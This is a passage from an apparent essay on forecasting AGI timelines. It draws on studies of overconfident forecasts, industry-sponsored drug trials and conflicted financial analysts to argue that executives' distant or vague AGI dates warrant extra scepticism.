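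In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found the same overconfidence among readers of his website who expected AGI soon and those who dismissed AI as a fad. He had asked them 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each they had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of human competitors the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to be right, but the readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the answer.

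### Drug trials and brokers' forecasts

Researchers have measured the effect of financial stakes more directly in medicine and finance. The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons between studies of drugs and medical devices. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) compared financial analysts whose firms had helped a company to sell shares with analysts whose firms had not. The analysts with this business tie recommended the shares more favourably and forecast faster long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. One plausible reason is that companies soon publish their earnings, whereas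 a forecast of long-term growth can't be checked for years. A distant date for AGI is more like a growth forecast, which gives some reason to distrust an executive's dates more when they are far off or vague. The drug results are harder to apply to AGI forecasts. A drug company can choose a weak rival treatment or leave bad results unpublished, and it may pay mainly for trials it expects to succeed. An executive who names a year for AGI has no trial to design, and the ratios from drug studies can't be used to work out how many years to add to that date.
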